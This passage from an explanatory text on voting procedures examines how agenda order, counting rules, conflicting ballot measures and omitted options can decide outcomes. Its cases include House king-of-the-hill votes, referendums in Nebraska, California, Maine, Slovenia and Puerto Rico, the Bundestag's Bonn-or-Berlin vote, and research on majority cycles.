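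Strategic voting can also protect Z under king of the hill. If Z has already passed and X comes last, the final vote is a choice between X and Z. The 218 members who prefer Z can vote X down, even though they prefer X to the original bill. As in other agendas made up of two-way majority votes, members who reason backwards from the final vote will choose the Condorcet winner if there is one. The committee's choice of order matters most when members judge each substitute only against the original bill.

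### How the House has used the two rules

The Rules Committee began using king of the hill in 1980. According to *Queen-of-the-Hill and Amendments to the FY16 Budget Resolution in the House* (Saturno, 2016), this let members vote on alternatives to the entire budget. The committee later extended the method to other bills, including a defence bill for which it set up ten separate contests, each over a different provision.

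The Congressional Research Service counted 87 such contests between 1981 and 1994. In 81 of them, at most one alternative passed, so there was no need to choose between passing alternatives. In two of the other six, the last alternative to pass also had the most votes. Queen of the hill would therefore have produced a different winner in only four contests, and in one of those the House was later able to readopt wording that it had replaced.

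These figures suggest that the order seldom overrode a larger vote, but they don't show how often it influenced members' votes. Members who expected a later substitute to win may have voted against an earlier one, or supported it only because it had no chance of surviving.

The committee switched to queen of the hill in 1995 and had used it seven times by September 2015. More than one alternative passed only once, in January 1995, when members considered six versions of a balanced budget amendment to the Constitution. A version that also required a three-fifths majority to raise taxes passed by 253 to 173, and one without that requirement passed by 293 to 139. The second prevailed with more votes and then won the final vote by 300 to 132. Choosing the version with the broadest support made sense because a constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of the House, and the 253 votes for the other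 version would not have been enough.

In 2015 the House used queen of the hill for six versions of the budget. Two came from the chairman of the budget committee and differed mainly over defence money. One failed by 105 to 319. The other passed by 219 to 208 and was the only version to do so, so the rule for choosing among passing versions was again not needed.

In 2018 some Republicans tried to force a queen-of-the-hill vote on four immigration bills against their party leaders' wishes. Their petition got 216 signatures, two fewer than it needed. The leaders instead brought two bills of their own choosing to a vote, and both failed.

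### The measure with more yes votes

Many US states use much the same rule as queen of the hill for referendums. If voters approve two conflicting measures, the one with more yes votes prevails, at least on the points where they conflict. This is simple to administer because it needs no extra question, but the winner can be a measure that most voters like less than its rival.

Suppose 100 people vote on a strict rent law, P, and a milder one, Q.

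| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Votes yes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | P | Q | Status quo | P and Q |
| 10 | P | Status quo | Q | P |
| 15 | Q | Status quo | P | Q |
| 30 | Status quo | Q | P | Neither |

Q passes with 60 yes votes and P with 55, so Q becomes law. Yet 55 of the 100 voters like P best, and P would beat Q by 55 to 45 in a two-way vote. The 45 people who voted yes to both laws gave Q most of its votes, but the ballot didn't let them show that they preferred P.

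If six of them had voted no to Q, it would have fallen to 54 votes and P would have won. But the 30 opponents of both laws can vote strategically too. If they expect P to pass, they can vote yes to Q as the lesser evil, which raises its total to 90. At least 36 of the 45 would then have to vote no to Q for P to win.

Counting yes votes instead of percentages can also favour measures listed early on the ballot. Suppose 520,000 of 900,000 voters approve the first measure on a long ballot. Some people stop answering before they reach its rival, listed ninth, which 510,000 of 850,000 approve. The first measure wins with 57.8 per cent support, although its rival has 60 per cent. An official who knows that people tend to stop partway through could therefore help a measure by listing it early.

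### Nebraska's two abortion amendments

In November 2024, Nebraskans voted on two constitutional amendments on abortion. Initiative 439 would have created a right to abortion until a fetus could survive outside the womb, or later if the patient's life or health required it. Initiative 434 banned abortion after the first three months of pregnancy, except in medical emergencies and cases of rape or incest.

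Under Nebraska's constitution, if both measures had passed, the one with more yes votes would have prevailed wherever they conflicted. The governor, Jim Pillen, who had signed the state's existing twelve-week abortion ban, would have been the first to decide whether they conflicted.

How he defined the conflict could have changed which provisions took effect. Initiative 434 restricted abortion only after the first three months. If both amendments had passed and 434 had received more votes, he could have compared them clause by clause, keeping the right created by 439 for the first three months and applying the ban after that. If he had instead treated the amendments as wholly incompatible, he would have discarded that right altogether.

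The main court challenge before the vote concerned a different rule. Opponents of 439 argued that it should not be on the ballot because it covered more than one subject. Another group argued that if the court removed 439 for this reason, it would have to remove 434 too. The Nebraska Supreme Court rejected the challenges in September and left both amendments on the ballot.

Initiative 434 passed with about 55 per cent of the vote, while 439 failed with about 49 per cent, so nobody had to rule on the conflict. The two percentages add up to 104, so at least about 4 per cent of voters approved both. Some may have misunderstood the measures. If another two per cent of voters had supported 439, it would also have passed, but with fewer yes votes than 434.

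### California's cancelling clauses

The people who write a measure can also try to decide in advance what it conflicts with. In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5 per cent tax on the wealth of people with more than $1 billion in assets. KQED's *California Billionaire Tax Trails in Early Results* reports that the tax would have applied to about 200 people and, according to its supporters, raised about $100 billion over five years.

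Billionaires who opposed the tax put two other measures on the ballot. Proposition 42 banned new state taxes on personal property, including shares and other financial assets. Proposition 41 would have required audits of programmes funded by new special taxes and banned new taxes whose revenue was exempt from the state's spending limit. Both contained clauses to cancel any conflicting measure that passed with fewer yes votes.

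When two approved measures conflicted, California's constitution already gave priority to the one with more yes votes. According to the text reproduced in the advocacy group GrowSF's *Annotated Legal Text*, Proposition 42 also declared that any new tax on personal property on the same ballot "shall be deemed to be in conflict" with it. If Proposition 42 got more yes votes, the whole of the other measure would be void, including any provisions compatible with Proposition 42.

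Courts may overrule a measure's drafters on whether it conflicts with another. In the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes* warned that Proposition 40 could be stopped even if a majority approved it, because "the courts could find" a conflict.

The cancelling clause probably mattered more for Proposition 41 than for Proposition 42, which banned the wealth tax anyway. The wealth tax measure, printed in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, exempted its revenue from the spending limit. A court might have resolved a conflict over that exemption by striking it out and keeping the tax. Under the cancelling clause, the same conflict could have voided the whole measure.

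A clause like this can make a vote for one measure help defeat another that the same voter supports. Suppose 55 of 100 voters want a wealth tax, and 30 of these also want audits. Of the 45 who oppose the tax, 35 want audits. If everyone votes yes to what they want, audits get 65 votes and the tax gets 55. If the audit measure contains a clause that cancels the tax, the tax is void because it got fewer votes, even though a majority wanted it. To save it, 11 of the 30 voters who want both measures would have to vote against audits.

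Putting two counter-measures on the ballot gave the tax's opponents two chances to cancel it, because the tax would have needed more yes votes than every conflicting measure that passed. Californians could vote yes to both counter-measures, so the two didn't have to split the opposition as they would have on a single-choice ballot.

The cancelling clauses were not needed. Voters rejected the wealth tax after its opponents outspent its supporters by more than 10 to 1 (LAist, *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax*, 2026). They also rejected the audit measure (KGTV, *California voters reject Proposition 41, AP reports*, 2026). Proposition 42 passed. It had 54 per cent of the vote when nearly 60 per cent of the expected votes had been counted (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections for their wealth*, 2026).

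Supporters of Proposition 42 advertised it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts, though billionaires provided most of the campaign's money. Yu and colleagues point out that many Democratic leaders wanted the wealthy to pay more but disliked how Proposition 40 was written. Even though the tax was defeated, Proposition 42 now prevents those leaders from considering a better-drafted tax on assets.

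Proposition 42 also included a clause to revive it if a conflicting measure with more votes superseded it but was later struck down in court. A similar case had arisen in California after voters approved two campaign finance measures in 1988, one with about 58 per cent of the vote and the other with about 53 per cent. The state's supreme court ruled that only the more popular measure could take effect. Federal courts then struck down much of that measure, and in 1993 the state court refused to revive the other.

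Some states try to prevent conflicts before measures reach the ballot. A 2025 Arkansas law prohibits sponsors from filing conflicting or duplicate measures, according to Ballotpedia's *Changes in 2025 to laws governing ballot measures*. But someone still has to decide which measures conflict, and a mistake can keep an option off the ballot.

### Maine votes twice on its forests

Maine uses a different procedure when its legislature answers a citizens' initiative with a competing measure. Voters choose the initiative, the competing measure or neither. If one of the measures gets more than half of the votes, it becomes law. Otherwise, the measure with more votes goes to a second vote on its own, provided it got more than a third of the votes in the first.

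In November 1996, Maine voted on an initiative to ban clearcutting, the felling of all the trees in an area at once. The competing measure, the Compact for Maine's Forests, set looser limits and had the support of Governor Angus King.

| Option in 1996 | Share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Compact | About 47% |
| Ban on clearcutting | About 29% |
| Neither | About 23% |

About three-quarters of voters chose some new restriction, and the compact came first by a wide margin. Under plurality rule, it would have become law. Instead, it went to a second vote in November 1997 and lost, with about 47 per cent in favour.

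The second vote suggests that many supporters of the ban did not want the compact as a substitute, although the first vote had looked like a case of vote splitting. They may have preferred the existing law, or hoped that rejecting the compact would lead to something stricter. The comparison is imperfect because fewer people voted in 1997, which was not a presidential election year, and some voters may have changed their minds.

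Maine's procedure prevents a measure from becoming law just because its opponents are divided. It gives much less protection to the option that comes second. The ban never faced the status quo alone, and voters never chose directly between it and the compact. The one-third requirement can also block a popular reform. In the parking example, schemes A and B would get 30 votes each, so neither would qualify for a second vote, although either would win that vote by 60 to 40.

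### Slovenia's missing majority

In December 1996, Slovenians voted on three electoral systems, although nobody had settled how to count a majority. Each system had its own question, but a voter could approve only one.

| Electoral system | Share of voters in favour |
|---|---|
| Majority system with two rounds | About 44.5% |
| Proportional system | About 26% |
| Mixed system | About 14% |

None of the three systems had the support of half the voters, but this did not necessarily mean that all three had failed. Each voter could approve only one, so someone who chose the proportional system did not necessarily oppose the majority system. The same uncertainty applied to the park's 43 votes under the Massachusetts grouping rule.

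In 1998, Slovenia's Constitutional Court ruled that the majority system had won. Parliament failed to introduce it and in 2000 wrote proportional representation into the constitution instead.

The majority system had a clear lead, but the count could not show whether it was the Condorcet winner. The proportional and mixed systems together had about 40 per cent. If their supporters preferred each other's system to the majority one, the result of a two-way vote would have depended on the remaining voters, and the ballot did not record how those voters ranked the three systems.

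Any definition of a majority would have been easier to defend if Slovenia had announced it before the vote. By 1998, everyone knew which system each definition would favour, so even an impartial court was in effect choosing a winner.

### What each rule rewards

Wagenaar notes that no voting method is generally accepted for referendums with more than two options. The two rent laws show how much the choice of method can matter. The table assumes that everyone votes sincerely and, under king of the hill, votes yes to any law they prefer to the status quo.

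| Rule | Winner | What helps an option win |
|---|---|---|
| King of the hill | Whichever law comes last | A late position |
| Most yes votes | Q, by 60 to 55 | Broad approval |
| Maine's procedure | P, with 55 of 100 votes | Being many voters' favourite, then beating the status quo if there is a second vote |
| Deciding question | P, by 55 to 45 | Being preferred to the other law |

King of the hill is the hardest rule to defend, because the order of the votes, which has nothing to do with the merits of the options, can decide the winner. Choosing the option with the most yes votes is more reasonable, especially if the winner will need wide support later, as the balanced budget amendment did. But a yes vote shows only that someone prefers an option to the status quo. If two options pass, the group has already decided it wants a change, and a deciding question, as in Switzerland, asks voters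 which of the two they prefer.

Asking voters to compare each pair of options becomes less convenient as the number of options grows. Three passing options need three comparisons, and six need 15. Voters could rank the options instead, and officials could work out every comparison from the rankings.

Neither method guarantees a winner. Ann, Ben and Cleo might each prefer all three of their options to the status quo, while their rankings of those options still form a majority cycle. Counting yes votes would not settle the choice, because each option would pass by 3 to 0. The procedural body would need a further tie-break.

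## Checking whether the ballot design decided the result

The two rent laws were easy to judge because the example listed every voter's ranking. After a real vote, officials usually publish only a total for each option, which is rarely enough to work out what would have won under a different rule.

In the invented Senate, banishment beat acquittal by 60 to 40 because the 25 senators who favoured death ranked banishment second. If they had ranked acquittal second, acquittal would have won that contest by 65 to 35, with the same first-choice totals. First-choice totals are enough on their own only when more than half of the voters put the same option first, since that option then beats every rival in a two-way vote whatever people's second choices are.

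### Five steps

1. Recover the voters' rankings. Ranked ballots are the best source. In a parliament that publishes names, an investigator can follow each member from one vote to the next. Otherwise, a survey has to do. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys in which people rated parties on an 11-point scale. Someone who gives B 4 points, A 2 and C 1 ranks them B, A, C.

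2. Work out every two-way majority. This shows whether there was a Condorcet winner and whether it won. A narrow majority in a survey may be due to chance, so Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 random resamples from each survey and repeated the comparisons on all of them.

3. Recount under other designs. These should be designs that the procedural body has used before, or could easily have defended, because someone can nearly always invent a strange ballot that changes the winner. The investigator also has to consider how people would have adapted. In Pliny's Senate, the supporters of death changed sides once the procedure changed.

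4. Test the exclusions. If two options could have coexisted, the recount should include the combination. The town could recount its votes on the park and the library under every known rule and still never find "both" unless somebody added it.

5. Treat intent as a separate question. If another reasonable design would have produced a different winner, the design affected the result, but perhaps nobody planned it. Proof of intent requires evidence that the body knew roughly how people would vote and chose the design for that reason. Levine and Plott admitted in print that they had steered their flying club, but few agenda-setters are so helpful.

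### Bonn or Berlin

When East and West Germany united in 1990, their treaty made Berlin the capital but did not settle where parliament and government would sit. The Bundestag, the German parliament, decided this in Bonn on 20 June 1991. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2016), the parliament's research service, describes the five motions before its members.

| Motion | Seat of parliament | Seat of government |
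|---|---|---|
| Bonn | Bonn | Bonn, with second offices in Berlin |
| Berlin | Berlin | Berlin, with mainly administrative parts staying in Bonn |
| Consensus | Berlin | Bonn |
| No separation | Same city as the government | Same city as parliament |
| Immediate move | Berlin | Berlin, with the decision taking effect at once |

According to Bode's *Die Hauptstadtfrage*, party leaders and the heads of the main state institutions had agreed on a voting procedure in April. On the day, the Bundestag's president, Rita Süssmuth, presented a plan from the Council of Elders, the committee that organises the chamber's business. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 12/34* (1991), the official record, describes the plan. Members would first vote yes or no on the consensus motion, and then on the motion against separation. The other three motions would go on a single card, on which each member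 could mark one. If none had a majority, the top two would go to a run-off. Süssmuth explained that some details departed from the rules of procedure, and members accepted the plan when she asked them.

The journal Blätter reported that the Bundestag rejected the consensus motion, which would have put parliament and government in different cities, by 489 to 147, with 18 abstentions. The motion to rule out such a separation failed too. Many members must have voted no both times, so a no vote is weak evidence of how a member ranked the options.

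Gregor Gysi then withdrew the motion for an immediate move. He feared that a first round on three motions would lead to widespread tactical voting in the second round. The two remaining motions went to a vote, and Berlin beat Bonn by 338 to 320.

### What another procedure would have done

Only the comparison between Berlin and Bonn is certain. Citing Leininger's 1993 article *The Fatal Vote*, von Negenborn writes in *Von der Vielfalt zur Einigung* (2025) that Berlin would probably have lost if the Bundestag had voted on it first, because the supporters of Bonn and of the consensus would have rejected it together. This is plausible because Berlin's majority was so small. If nine of the members who eventually voted for Berlin had held out for the consensus and voted no, the motion would have failed in a 329 to 329 tie, since it needed more yes votes than no votes to pass.

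The official record also allows a rough estimate of members' first choices. It lists 17 sponsors of the consensus motion, of whom 13 voted for Berlin in the final vote and 4 for Bonn. If all 147 supporters of the consensus split the same way, about 112 voted for Berlin and 35 for Bonn. Subtracting them from the final totals leaves about 285 members whose first choice was Bonn and 226 whose first choice was Berlin, in addition to the 147 whose first choice was the consensus.

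| Procedure | Likely winner | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One choice each, most votes wins | Bonn | At least 83 of the 147 preferring Berlin to Bonn |
| One choice each, then a run-off | Berlin | The 147 being all of the consensus's first-choice support |
| Two-way comparisons | Possibly the consensus | At least 183 of Bonn's 285 supporters preferring it to Berlin, and at least 183 of Berlin's 226 preferring it to Bonn |

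The result for the run-off is the most secure, because the consensus would have come last however its supporters split between the cities. The result for plurality rule assumes that 17 sponsors, all from the Christian Democratic group, were roughly typical of the consensus's supporters. There is some margin for error, since the result holds if at least 57 per cent of those supporters preferred Berlin, and 76 per cent of the sponsors did.

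The third result is close to a guess. Supporters of each city might have ranked the consensus second because it looks like a compromise. But some members thought that a parliament and a government in different cities could not work properly, and they may have ranked it last. If most of Bonn's supporters preferred the consensus to Berlin, and enough of Berlin's supporters preferred Bonn to the consensus, there was a majority cycle. All three estimates also assume that the 147 sincerely liked the consensus best, and that nobody who liked it best voted no.

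Gysi's withdrawal probably made no difference, because the planned run-off already protected Berlin from vote splitting. Without a run-off, the result could have been close. Fifteen members of his group voted for Berlin, and if they had marked his motion instead, Berlin would have led Bonn by only 323 to 320.

Berlin and Bonn were only partly exclusive options. Parliament needed one main seat, but ministries could be divided, and the Berlin motion reserved a share of them for Bonn. Seven ministries eventually moved their main offices to Berlin, and seven kept theirs in Bonn.

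There is little sign that the procedure was designed to help one city. Von Negenborn sees no reason to think that the Council of Elders pursued its own interests, and members openly accepted its plan. The final margin was 18 votes, so anyone trying to help one city through the design would have taken a considerable risk.

### Puerto Rico in 2012

In November 2012, Puerto Ricans voted on two questions about their relationship with the United States. The first was whether to keep the present territorial status. The second was a choice between statehood, independence and a "sovereign free associated state". Elections in Puerto Rico's *November 6, 2012 Political Status Plebiscite Canvass* gives the totals.

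| Answer | Votes | Share of valid answers | Share of all ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present status | 828,077 | 46.0% | 44.1% |
| Do not keep it | 970,910 | 54.0% | 51.7% |
| Statehood | 834,191 | 61.2% | 44.4% |
| Sovereign free associated state | 454,768 | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| Independence | 74,895 | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Second question left blank | 498,604 | Not counted | 26.5% |

Supporters of statehood pointed to majorities on both questions. Latino Decisions' *The Results of the 2012 Plebiscite on Puerto Rico's Political Status* describes another of their arguments, that more people chose statehood on the second question than chose the present status on the first. On the final count, the difference was 6,114 votes. But the same person could do both, by voting to keep the present status and then naming statehood as the best alternative.

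Only 67,267 people left the first question blank, over 430,000 fewer than left the second blank. Some of those who skipped only the second may have had no opinion, but it didn't list the present status, so supporters of that status had nothing to mark. Pantojas-García writes in *Puerto Rico's seven status plebiscites* that the pro-commonwealth and pro-independence parties told people to cast blank ballots in protest, and that leaving these out of the count inflated the majorities for statehood. Senator Wicker's office made the same objection to the 61 per cent figure in *Despite Ballot Obstacles, Puerto Ricans Still Support Commonwealth Status*.

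Counting the blank ballots reduces statehood's share to 44 per cent, but that still does not show how many people liked statehood best. The invented electorate below produces almost the same percentages as the real one.

| Voters | Present status | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Keep | Blank |
| 8 | Keep | Statehood |
| 12 | Keep | Free association |
| 37 | Change | Statehood |
| 13 | Change | Free association |
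| 4 | Change | Independence |

Here 54 of 100 people want a change, and 45 of the 74 who answer the second question (61 per cent) choose statehood, but only 37 people like statehood best. The published totals don't show whether statehood would beat the present status, because that depends on the 17 people who want free association or independence. The present status wins by 63 to 37 if all 17 prefer it to becoming a US state, and loses by 54 to 46 if they all prefer statehood.

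Puerto Rico's 2012 ballot did not let voters choose directly between statehood and the present status. A Swiss deciding question also leaves out the status quo, but it counts only if both proposals have already won majorities against it. The 54 per cent who rejected Puerto Rico's present status included people who wanted different replacements, much like the combined vote for death and banishment that Pliny's opponents wanted.

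The evidence of intent is stronger here than in Bonn. The government holding the vote favoured statehood, and after the votes of 1993 and 1998 it had a good idea of how many people wanted to keep some form of commonwealth. But the evidence is still circumstantial, and a direct vote might have produced a majority for statehood anyway.

### A survey in which the counting rule made no difference

In March 2018, the Netherlands held a referendum on a law that gave the intelligence services wider powers to collect data. The law lost, with 46.5 per cent in favour, 49.4 per cent against and the rest blank. In the days before the vote, Wagenaar asked 1,671 people from a representative panel to rank four options and to tick all those they could accept:

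- the new law
- the new law with stricter rules on storing and sharing data
- the new law with those rules and stronger independent oversight
- the old law.

| Method | Result for the law with stricter rules and oversight |
|---|---|
| Most first choices | First with 35%, ahead of the new law with 27% |
| Eliminating the option with fewest first choices | Wins with 61% |
| Eliminating the option with most last choices | Wins with 52% |
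| Borda count | 3,225 points, ahead of 2,793 |
| Ticking acceptable options | 69%, ahead of 56% |
| Two-way votes | Beats the new law with 58%, the milder amendment with 60% and the old law with 72% |

All six counting methods produced the same winner. Leaving options off the ballot had a much bigger effect. Voters in the referendum could only accept or reject the new law, although 47 per cent of the panel liked one of the two amended versions best. Just under half of those who planned to vote against the new law considered the old law the best option.

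The methods gave different results for second place. The milder amendment came second under the Borda count and when people ticked the options they found acceptable, but Wagenaar's elimination count removed it first because it had the fewest first choices. If the winning option had not been on the ballot, the counting rule might have mattered. Wagenaar also cites four-option Irish polls on NATO membership and abortion, where all the methods gave the same result whenever one option had more than half of the first choices, but sometimes gave different results when none did.

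The survey is a limited guide to a real vote. Wagenaar wrote the two amended versions herself, based on objections raised during the campaign. She did not tell people how she would count their answers, and no party was campaigning for the amendments, so people had little opportunity to vote strategically.

### How often majority cycles occur

Ranked ballots have made cycles much easier to look for. *BallotRank* (2026), which proposes a new counting method, uses data from political elections and polls on a free website. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) uses data from ranked-choice elections. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) uses a wider collection that includes sports results and city rankings.

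| Source | Contests | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| *BallotRank* | 538 US ranked-choice elections | 536 |
| *BallotRank* | 1,070 Scottish council elections | 1,056 |
| *BallotRank* | 22,309 online polls | 73.6% |
| *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* | 421 ranked-choice elections | 419 |
| *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* | Mixed collection | 86% |

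Some of the contests without a Condorcet winner had no cycle, because a tie can also prevent one option from beating every other. Ties are common in small groups, which may explain part of the lower figure for online polls. The type of question also matters. In the mixed collection, only 37 per cent of the city rankings had a Condorcet winner.

Barbaro and Kurella looked for cycles in 253 national elections in 59 countries, using surveys of 424,413 people. They found none in the 212 parliamentary elections and one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the survey to correct for under-represented groups of voters. From earlier research, they identified only two national elections that probably had a cycle, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

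They suggest that cycles are rare because people's opinions of parties follow only one or a few lines of conflict. That explanation may not apply to every vote on proposals. A 2004 referendum in the canton of Bern, with a citizens' counter-proposal and a deciding question, produced a cycle. When self-interested members divide a sum of money, as in the example with 12 million, a majority can always find a split it prefers to the current one.

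### Riker, Mackie and the Powell amendment

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker argued that agenda manipulation is pervasive. He thought losing politicians could add an option or raise a new issue to divide the winning side. Observers usually see only the final votes and cannot tell a manipulated result from a genuine one, so he concluded that it makes little sense to call a result the will of the people. He supported this with cases from American history. Gerry Mackie re-examined them in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that Riker had misjudged what the participants wanted, and that the majority cycles Riker described probably did not exist.

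In one of these cases, in 1956, the US House of Representatives considered a bill to help pay for school buildings. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill.

| Members | Powell amendment | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| 132 | Yes | Yes |
| 97 | Yes | No |
| 67 | No | Yes |
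| 130 | No | No |

The amendment won by 229 to 197, and the amended bill lost by 227 to 199. Riker believed the original bill would have beaten the status quo. If so, there was a cycle, because the amended bill beat the original, the original beat the status quo, and the status quo beat the amended bill. He thought many of the 97, who were mostly Republicans, opposed federal aid and supported the amendment only to turn southern Democrats against the bill. Mackie argued that the original bill would also have failed, which would make the status quo the Condorcet winner.

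The dispute is about whether the original bill would have beaten the status quo, a vote the House never held. The bill needed 214 of these 426 members. The 67 would have supported it, since they accepted even the version they liked less. None of the 97 would have, whether they had voted sincerely or strategically. Those who sincerely preferred the amended bill to the original liked the original least of all, and those who backed the amendment to kill the bill preferred the status quo to both versions.

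The original bill therefore needed 147 of the remaining 262 members. Some of the 132 who voted yes twice would have refused to fund segregated schools. Some of the 130 who voted no twice would have welcomed money without conditions, while others opposed federal aid of any kind. The two votes do not show how large these groups were, so Riker's claim of a cycle depends on his estimate of their sizes.

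The newer evidence supports Mackie's view that cycles are rare, at least in elections. It is a weaker test of Riker's claim that politicians create cycles deliberately, because surveys about parties do not cover what happens when a legislator adds an amendment for that purpose. But Riker needed to show that such tactics regularly work, and the evidence about the Powell amendment is too uncertain to do that.

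### Changing the result without a cycle

Even if Mackie is right about cycles, a ballot's design can still defeat a Condorcet winner, and vote splitting is the best-documented way this happens. Steiner (2023), in *Plurality Rule, Majority Principle and Indeterminacy in German Elections*, used survey data to simulate how voters in each district ranked the candidates in Germany's 2017 election. In the simulations, every district had a Condorcet winner, but plurality rule failed to elect that candidate in about one in ten. In the mixed collection of contests, when there was a Condorcet winner, plurality rule and the Borda count each chose it 88 per cent of the time. Eliminating the option with the fewest first choices did so 94 per cent of the time.

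Failures are rarer in American ranked-choice elections. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* reports that they fail to elect the Condorcet winner 1.1 per cent of the time. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) cites a study which found that removing a losing candidate would have changed the winner in 2 of 170 elections. In a well-known failure, Andy Montroll lost the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, although he would have beaten each of his rivals in a two-way vote.

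These low rates come from places that already let voters rank candidates, which guards against vote splitting. Many of the contests were also one-sided. In 228 of the 421 elections in the Borda study, one candidate had more than half of the first choices and would have won under plurality rule, with a run-off or in two-way comparisons. An average over all elections is therefore a poor guide to the close, three-sided disputes in which a procedural body has most to gain from a particular design.

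Ranked ballots also cannot reveal missing options, because people can rank only what is on the list. The Dutch panel had a clear Condorcet winner, but Wagenaar found it only because she added it to the options herself.

Bundling can also change a result even when there is no cycle. Suppose three voters would each gain 3 from a new clinic, while a tax break would cost two of them 1 each and give the third 2. In separate votes, the clinic passes 3 to 0 and the tax break fails 2 to 1. The clinic alone is the Condorcet winner. But if a chair offers the two only as a bundle, it passes 3 to 0 because every voter gains overall. An investigator would have to ask the voters about each part to discover that most of them did not want the tax break.
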